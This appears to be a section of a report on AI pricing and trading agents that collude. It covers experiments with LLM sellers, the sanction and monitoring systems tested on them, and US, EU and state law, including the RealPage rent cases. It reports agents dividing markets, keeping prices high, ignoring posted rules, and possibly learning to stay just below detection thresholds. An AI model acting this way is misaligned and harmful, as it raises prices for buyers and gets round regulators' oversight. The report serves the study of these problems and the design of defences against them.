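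### How large does a fine have to be?

Suppose colluding adds 12.5% to a period's competitive profit, as it does for the two traders in the Kyle market, and an authority catches 5% of colluding periods. In 20 colluding periods, a firm gains

20 × 12.5% = 2.5 periods' competitive profit

and pays one fine on average. To deter it, the fine must exceed 2.5 periods' competitive profit. If the authority caught only 1% of colluding periods, the fine would have to exceed 12.5 periods' profit.

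A fixed fine that is too small can encourage worse behaviour. At a 5% detection rate, a fine of two periods' profit costs a cartel 10% of a period's profit on average. A cartel that raises its profit by 5% would therefore lose money, but one that raises it by 12.5% would still gain. Damages avoid this problem because they grow with the overcharge. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that in Harrington's 2005 model, fixed fines alone did not change the price that a cartel eventually settled on, while damages lowered it.

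#### Making the agent feel the fine

A fine deters a learning agent only if it is included in the data the agent learns from. A Q-learning program updates its estimates from the profit it records each period. If the company's lawyers pay a fine two years later, the recorded profit doesn't change, and neither does the program's behaviour. Subtracting the fine from recorded profit on the day it arrives could be worse, because a program that happened to be testing a low price that day would lower its estimate of the profit from low prices. The fine may still work indirectly, by persuading managers to replace or retrain the program.

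A better method is to subtract the expected fine from the profit of every colluding period. In the example, the expected fine would be 5% of 2.5, or 12.5% of a period's competitive profit.

Garra tested a similar deduction on LLM sellers. The experiment repeated the Fish study's pricing game with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices, and compared three remedies.

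| Remedy | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages subtracted from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller that charges random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The deduction grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents did not know the formula and saw only their reduced profits. A search of their plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The deduction therefore worked like an ordinary cost.

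Adding a third seller lowered prices most, although that seller's prices centred on 1.47, the competitive price for two firms, so it was not trying to undercut anyone. A third seller by itself reduces the competitive price to about 1.38, but the agents charged even less. New entrants have had a similar effect on human firms. According to Idowu and colleagues, three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered in 2012. However, a regulator usually cannot create a new competitor.

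These results are preliminary because Garra used one model and seven runs per remedy. The deduction also relied on knowing the competitive price, which real authorities have to estimate.

#### Penalising retaliation instead of high prices

Sivachandran and Paleja avoid this problem by penalising a program for responding to its rivals. Suppose a program charges $14 with a probability of 90% and $12 with a probability of 10% after its rival has kept its price high, but 20% and 80% after the rival has cut it. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences in probability:

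½ × (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7.

The program loses profit in proportion to this number each period. A program that ignores its rival scores 0 and loses nothing. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough penalty eliminates collusion sustained by threats, provided that learning settles down and certain other conditions hold. They have no such proof for the second component of their method, which nudges programs towards the competitive outcome. In experiments, the method substantially reduced collusion by Q-learning programs that set prices or quantities.

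The proof assumes that punishment is what keeps prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* argues instead that Q-learning programs keep prices high because they stop trying price cuts once they no longer experiment. If so, prices may stay high even without the threat of punishment. The penalty can also apply to honest sellers, since a seller that maximizes only its current profit lowers its price somewhat after a rival does. A firm would also have to build this penalty into its own software, which it has little reason to do unless a regulator requires it.

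### Published rules and sanctions for LLM sellers

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforcement to a written prohibition. It used the market from the Lin study, in which two firms can each make two products and often divide the products between themselves. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs.

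In one condition the agents had no rules. In another, their instructions prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and said that their decisions might be monitored. The third condition worked as follows:

1. Before the first round, the system publishes a file that lists every possible status of a firm, what moves a firm from one to another, and the penalties.
2. A simple program, not an LLM, checks production figures each round for signs such as firms changing output together or specialising in different products.
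3. A firm that shows these signs gets a warning, then a fine, and eventually a suspension. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
4. Firms can earn their way back. Two rounds of improvement earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level.
5. Each agent reads its own status and its rival's before it decides how much to produce.

The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and market concentration with the competitive outcome.

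| | No rules | Written prohibition | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the top rating of 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average rating in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini's average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. Garra's warning lowered prices, so written rules can help, but neither experiment supports relying on them.

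The system could deter the agents partly because it checked every round. By the Lin study's figures, dividing the market raises a firm's profit from about $1,444 to $1,800 a round. A 35% fine would take $630 of the $1,800, so it deters a firm only if the chance of being caught is at least 57%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough. If the chance were 5%, even the highest fine would not deter the firm.

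The agents read the rules but did not always obey them. Across the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 runs had at least one sanction. It suspended firms only 12 times, which was probably fortunate because suspending one of two firms gives the other a monopoly.

It is less clear how much customers would gain. The detector and the collusion rating both measure specialisation and concentration, and the notices told firms to diversify their products. Agents could lower their rating by making more of both products, whether or not prices fell. The fines themselves may account for part of the drop in profit. A firm that specialises because it has lower costs is not necessarily colluding, so the rule could punish efficient production. The notices also gave agents regular feedback, which the written prohibition did not, and the experiment does not separate the effect of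 this feedback from that of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They did not test markets with more than two firms, or firms that could communicate with each other.

### Rewarding whoever breaks ranks first

Leniency programmes spare the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel whose other members paid €2.93 billion, according to Idowu and colleagues. They suggest that platforms could offer similar immunity to the first agent that reports a cartel and hands over its logs, or pay bounties to agents assigned to look for collusion.

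An agent that has learned to charge high prices without any concept of collusion cannot confess to colluding. A proposal by Banerjee (2023), which Idowu and colleagues describe, does not depend on confession. The platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price for lost revenue, but only if the other sellers respond by cutting theirs. Suppose the payment restores the seller's profit to C, what it earned in the cartel. A seller that cuts its price then earns D, the higher profit from undercutting the others, in the first period and C afterwards, which is better than cooperating at any discount factor. If the promise works, all the sellers cut their prices and the platform never has to pay.

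Sellers could abuse such a scheme by taking turns cutting prices and collecting the money. A reward therefore has to be large enough to break up a cartel but small enough that sellers don't collude to collect it. A platform would also struggle to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since honest rivals often respond to a price cut with one of their own. If a platform rewards reports, agents might accuse innocent competitors, and checking each accusation takes time.

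### Excluding repeat offenders

Idowu and colleagues propose several levels of exclusion. A platform could first limit an agent to low-value trades under closer supervision, then suspend it, and finally ban it. It could also take away a capability, such as messaging, and let the agent keep trading.

These penalties work only if they attach to a lasting identity. Since a banned agent can return under a new name, a ban should apply to its operator as well. Requiring a deposit from each operator would make new names more expensive, though it would discourage small newcomers. Banning an entire model would affect many innocent operators who use it.

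### Which rules suit which group?

| Group | Rules that are more likely to help | Rules that are unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| One operator with many accounts | Position limits and cancellation charges across linked accounts; excluding the operator | Leniency; delayed prices |
| Independent agents that talk | Fines; leniency; removing the message channel | Cancellation charges |
| Silent learners | Steering; new competitors; penalties included in training | Leniency that requires a confession |
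| A herd | Halts; price bands; more varied models | Fines; leniency; exclusion |

Leniency for members who report the group does not work when a single operator runs all the accounts, and delaying prices does not stop that operator from knowing what its own accounts are doing. Leniency works better on agents that communicate with each other, because one of them can hand over their messages as evidence. In a herd, no one has planned anything and the members may all lose money, so there may be no profit for a fine to remove.

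If agents have learned to coordinate without communicating, adding a new competitor may be enough to limit them, provided no rival would punish a price cut. If rivals would punish one, the platform also has to protect what the newcomer gains by cutting its price, which it can do by steering buyers based on sellers' past behaviour.

Using a greater variety of models should help against herding but is less certain to help against cartels. Idowu and colleagues recommend it to reduce collusion, citing *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. But in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

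Combining rules can also cause problems. Blocking messages between sellers may remove the evidence that a leniency programme needs. Excluding a seller leaves fewer competitors, and a deposit that discourages banned operators from returning also keeps out newcomers who might undercut a cartel.

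## Who is liable when agents coordinate without an agreement?

An AI agent cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so any penalty for what a group of agents does falls on a person or a company. The laws that matter most are those on cartels and market manipulation. Cartel law generally requires proof that competitors agreed, or did something close to it. Market manipulation law requires proof, in some jurisdictions, that somebody meant to mislead other traders. Legislators wrote both with people in mind, and agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating may meet neither test.

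### The agreement test

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. Courts can infer an agreement from competitors' conduct even if nothing was written down, but matching prices are not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint that alleged little more than parallel behaviour, because competitors who watch one another can make the same decision independently.

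Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between companies. It also bans "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice still allows a company to adapt to what it sees its rivals doing. In the 1993 wood pulp case, it ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

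Suppose a petrol station raises its price by five cents, and the station across the road sees the sign and does the same. This is lawful in both the EU and the US. If the first owner phones the second a day earlier to announce the increase, and the second follows, EU law presumes that the call influenced the second owner's price. To find the owners liable, a US court would have to infer from the call and the increase that the second owner had accepted an invitation to raise prices.

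### The intent test

US law defines spoofing in commodity markets as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. Securities law bans a series of trades that moves a share's price if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Broader bans on deceptive schemes in both securities and commodities law also cover reckless conduct, which roughly means ignoring an obvious danger.

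Liability under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends mainly on effects. Under Article 12, an order can be manipulation if it is likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or to fix the price at an artificial level. The trader has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed a practice the regulator accepts. A separate EU directive requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases.

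The difference matters when nobody told an agent to deceive. If a program instructed only to make money learns to place and cancel large orders, an EU regulator can act on the misleading orders alone, while a US regulator needs evidence of someone's state of mind. Hall (2026) writes that securities laws often assume an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control, and that agentic AI may make such a person hard to find.

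### Four cases

The table gives the likely position if a regulator seeks civil penalties. Courts have not yet decided most of these questions for AI agents.

| Case | Cartel law | US manipulation law | EU manipulation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator orders its own agents to manipulate a market | Usually does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Rivals use one vendor's software | Depends on what they share and know | Applies if someone meant to mislead or was reckless | Applies if their orders distort the market |
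| Agents agree by message, unprompted | Probably applies | Uncertain | Applies if their orders distort the market |
| Agents learn to collude silently | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | Uncertain |

**An operator gives the order.** US and EU law do not treat twenty accounts under one operator as competitors, so their coordination is not a cartel. Manipulation law covers this case well because the operator's instructions are evidence of intent. Outside financial markets, as with the fraudulent car listings in *Agent Bazaar*, an authority would have to use fraud or consumer law.

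**Rivals use one vendor's software.** Competitors can agree through a third party without meeting. In 1939 the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each received the same demands from a cinema chain, knew the others had too, and complied. The EU's closest precedent involves Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system that sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had colluded, unless they had objected or otherwise distanced themselves.

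Sharing a supplier is not unlawful by itself. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software but had not pooled confidential information through it.

The sellers in the auction experiment proposed minimum prices to one another in messages, which are the kind of evidence cartel investigators hope to find. The harder issue is whether an agent's promise counts as its company's. US law holds companies responsible for employees who break the rules at work. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction for a boycott even though its human purchasing agent had acted against company policy.

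EU law treats employees similarly but is more lenient about outside contractors. In a 2016 case about a contractor that had prepared competing bids for three companies, the Court of Justice held that a company is liable for such a contractor's conduct only if it controlled the contractor, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant under the company's direction or control, so the company could not avoid liability by blaming the algorithm.

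Agents can collude without any communication between the companies that use them. Two pricing programs may respond only to each other's public prices, as a petrol station does when it follows its rival's sign. This makes it hard to find an agreement or a concerted practice, even if the programs punish price cuts.

In financial markets, liability depends on what the agents learn to do. Trading agents that push a price past the asset's value and then sell to trend followers may well create an artificial price under the EU regulation. Agents that only place smaller orders do not obviously mislead anyone, although the price becomes less informative. In either case, a company in a US court could argue that it had told its program only to earn a profit.

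### RealPage and the rent-setting cases

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024, in one of the first cases to allege that competitors had coordinated through software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products based their recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies.

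The complaint accused RealPage and landlords of two unlawful agreements under Section 1, one to share sensitive information and the other to use software that aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software. A landlord considering a rent cut would normally have to guess whether the building next door was struggling to find tenants, but software that has the neighbour's figures removes much of that uncertainty. The government also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the software's normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents.

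RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms, some with narrow exceptions, are:

- RealPage may not use competing landlords' confidential data when the software calculates a rent.
- It may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
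- Its existing models may not use confidential data to distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models may not distinguish areas smaller than the country.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and must set their own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically.
- Any limit on how far the software can move a rent must be the same for increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

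These terms deal with confidential data and with features that discourage landlords from deciding for themselves. They would not stop separate landlords' agents from learning to match one another's advertised rents.

Renters brought their own cases. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports that on 15 October 2026 a Tennessee court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, all of whom deny wrongdoing. About $222 million will remain after legal fees and similar deductions, but before administration costs. The payment formula uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 a month on a monthly rent of $1,500.

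The renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue, according to IBTimes UK, although *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the lawsuit as settled. RealPage may settle those claims too. In October the judge agreed to consider objections from state attorneys general to a possible further deal, according to *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* (Beck, 2026). North Carolina's separate case was still active in May, when WSOC-TV reported on the federal settlement.

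The main defendants' settlements show which practices the government considered most harmful and what landlords would pay to avoid a trial, but they do not establish whether the software was illegal.

### California's law on shared pricing algorithms

A California law in force since 1 January 2026 covers pricing algorithms in every industry. The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's letter to fuel companies, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), quotes its main provisions. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt the algorithm's recommendations.

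The law's definition covers public as well as confidential data, and could arguably include a general-purpose LLM that two shops both use to track each other's prices. But without an agreement or coercion, the shops have not broken this law, even if their agents learn to keep prices high. Brumfield (2026), in *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion*, notes that the law does not define coercion, and that some lawyers think it mostly restates what was already illegal.

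A bigger change may be that lawsuits can get further, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. It must still make an agreement plausible. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* calls the change a dramatic lowering of the standard, whereas Brumfield thinks most California courts already applied the lower standard. If Mondaq is right, more plaintiffs will get far enough to demand a company's documents, which in a case about AI agents could include instructions and logs that outsiders never see.

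A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million per violation and added civil penalties of up to $1 million. It applies to all violations of California's main antitrust law.

Drivers have already sued under the new algorithm law. According to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*, a class action filed in June 2026 accuses the owners of more than 1,700 California petrol stations of coordinating through pricing software from Kalibrate. The complaint claims that stations using the software charge 6 to 30 cents more per gallon, and that one feature lets them start or join a price rise across an area. The software described in these allegations is closer to an AI agent than software that recommends rents, because it connects directly to the stations' signs and pumps.

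California may go further. A draft by the commission that advises its legislature would make it unlawful for "one or more persons" to act in restraint of trade, according to Mondaq's *California Antitrust Law Changes Underscore State's Intent To Maximize Deterrence*. Read literally, this wording would not require an agreement. In late August 2026, business groups were still fighting a wider rewrite of the state's antitrust law, according to *Lawsuit threat less, but CA antitrust rewrite still risky for CA economy* (Bilyk, 2026).

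### New York's law and the free speech problem

New York's law covers only housing and took effect on 15 December 2025. *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (New York State Senate, 2025) applies to software that collects rents or similar data from at least two separate landlords, processes the data, and recommends rents or other terms. Subsection 2 forbids anyone to help landlords agree not to compete, for example by running such software. Subsection 3 treats a landlord that sets rents on the software's recommendation as party to an unlawful agreement. Both subsections apply only if the person acted "knowingly or with reckless disregard".

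Under subsection 3 of New York's law, prosecutors would not have to show that two landlords had agreed on anything, because following the software would count as an agreement. RealPage sued before the law took effect, and on 29 September 2026 a federal court temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing that subsection.

The court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects to some extent. A state can restrict such speech if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well. But Subsection 3 does not distinguish between confidential and public data. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the court read the subsection as banning a landlord from taking advice from a consultant who had used software to analyse only public rents.

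The decision was narrow. The court described it as a "close call", according to *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026), and left Subsection 2 in force. Private plaintiffs can still sue. In October the attorney general asked the court to reverse itself, and RealPage opposed the request two weeks later (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026). No ruling on the request had been reported by the start of December.

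New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, may be easier to defend because it focuses on confidential information. It also forbids software companies to facilitate "parallel pricing" among landlords, according to Lowenstein Sandler, so it covers more than explicit agreements. But it still applies only when a company acts as an intermediary. Two landlords whose separate agents read only free public listings would probably fall outside it.

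### Too little law or too much?

The competition cases that progressed in 2026 concerned software that people had chosen and could usually overrule. Besides RealPage's settlement, the US government's settlement with Greystar, a large landlord, received final approval in March. Another landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. None of these cases addressed AI agents colluding by themselves.

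Prompers, Ford and Plötz, of the law firm Linklaters, argue that companies cannot escape liability just because an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to examine how a company designed and supervised its agents and whether it could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. This test resembles the EU's rule for contractors. Liability could also widen without any new law, because each published experiment and each episode like the Hugging Face attack makes it harder for a company to claim that it could not have predicted the outcome.

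A columnist in Mint who predicted nine years earlier that the law could not deal with colluding algorithms now worries that it "may reach too far". Suppose a small shop tells an LLM to maximise its long-run profit, and the model avoids undercutting a rival. If that instruction alone made the shop liable for a cartel, ordinary business advice would become risky. Shops might avoid useful software, or use agents that ignore competitors' prices and so fail to match their discounts.

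Others think the law does too little. Dou says in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that regulators have not clarified how existing rules apply to AI-powered trading. Some scholars would drop the agreement test. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1969 that tacit collusion should count as a violation, and in 2013 the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow made a broader case for judging conduct by its economic effects.

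Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the US government's antitrust division, gave the classic reply in 1962 when he asked what a court could order such firms to do. A court cannot tell a manager to ignore what a rival charges, and if it sets the price itself, it becomes a price regulator.

Turner's objection is weaker when software sets the prices. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban pricing algorithms that do certain things, such as punish a rival for cutting its price. An investigator can run a program repeatedly to see how it responds, which is impossible with a manager, and a court can order the company to remove the response. But honest sellers also lower their prices somewhat when a rival does, so the law would need a threshold for how strong a response is allowed, and the right threshold differs between markets.

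The two sides are partly talking about different cases. Existing law covers an operator that orders the manipulation, and probably companies whose agents make explicit deals. It leaves a gap for silent collusion, which simulations show is possible, though they don't show how common it is. Testing suspect agents would fill that gap more precisely than presuming guilt from high prices, because agents that bargain badly can also produce high prices.

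### Three proposals

**Strict liability** would make operators pay for the harm their agents cause, whatever the operators knew or intended. Operators would then have a reason to supervise their agents even when nobody could prove a plan, and victims would not have to find an incriminating email or an employee who was at fault.

For silent collusion, though, a court would have to measure the harm against a competitive price that nobody has observed. Two shops that charge $13 would owe $3 per sale if the competitive price is $10 and nothing if it is $13. Making them pay compensation whenever a court's estimate was lower than their price would amount to the price regulation that Turner warned about. Strict liability is more workable when the harm is easier to measure, as when an operator's agents flood a website and someone has to spend weeks cleaning it up.

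**A duty to test agents before deployment** already exists in part, because EU rules require firms to test trading algorithms before use, mainly to check that they behave as intended and do not contribute to disorderly trading. A wider duty could require sellers and traders to run each agent against copies of itself and common rival models, force one agent to cut its price, and record how the others respond.

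Whether an agent colludes depends on the other agents in the market. A program that competes hard in testing may learn to compete less against its actual rival, and small changes in an LLM's instructions can alter the result. Companies could make the test more realistic by swapping agents with their competitors, but each would then see in detail how the others set prices. An authority could run the combined tests itself, although it would need to repeat them after every significant update.

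Records of who deployed which agent would help courts in either system. In the EU, reports of financial trades must already identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. Online sellers could similarly record each agent's model, version, instructions and dates of use. Investigators could then check whether a company chose a set of instructions because it had noticed that they produced higher prices.

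Where liability depends on what a company knew, a thorough record is evidence against it, so managers may prefer vague instructions and little testing. Requiring companies to keep thorough records would reduce this problem but would not settle the hardest cases. Complete, honest records could show that two companies separately deployed ordinary profit-seeking agents, and a court that still required an agreement would have no basis for punishing either company.
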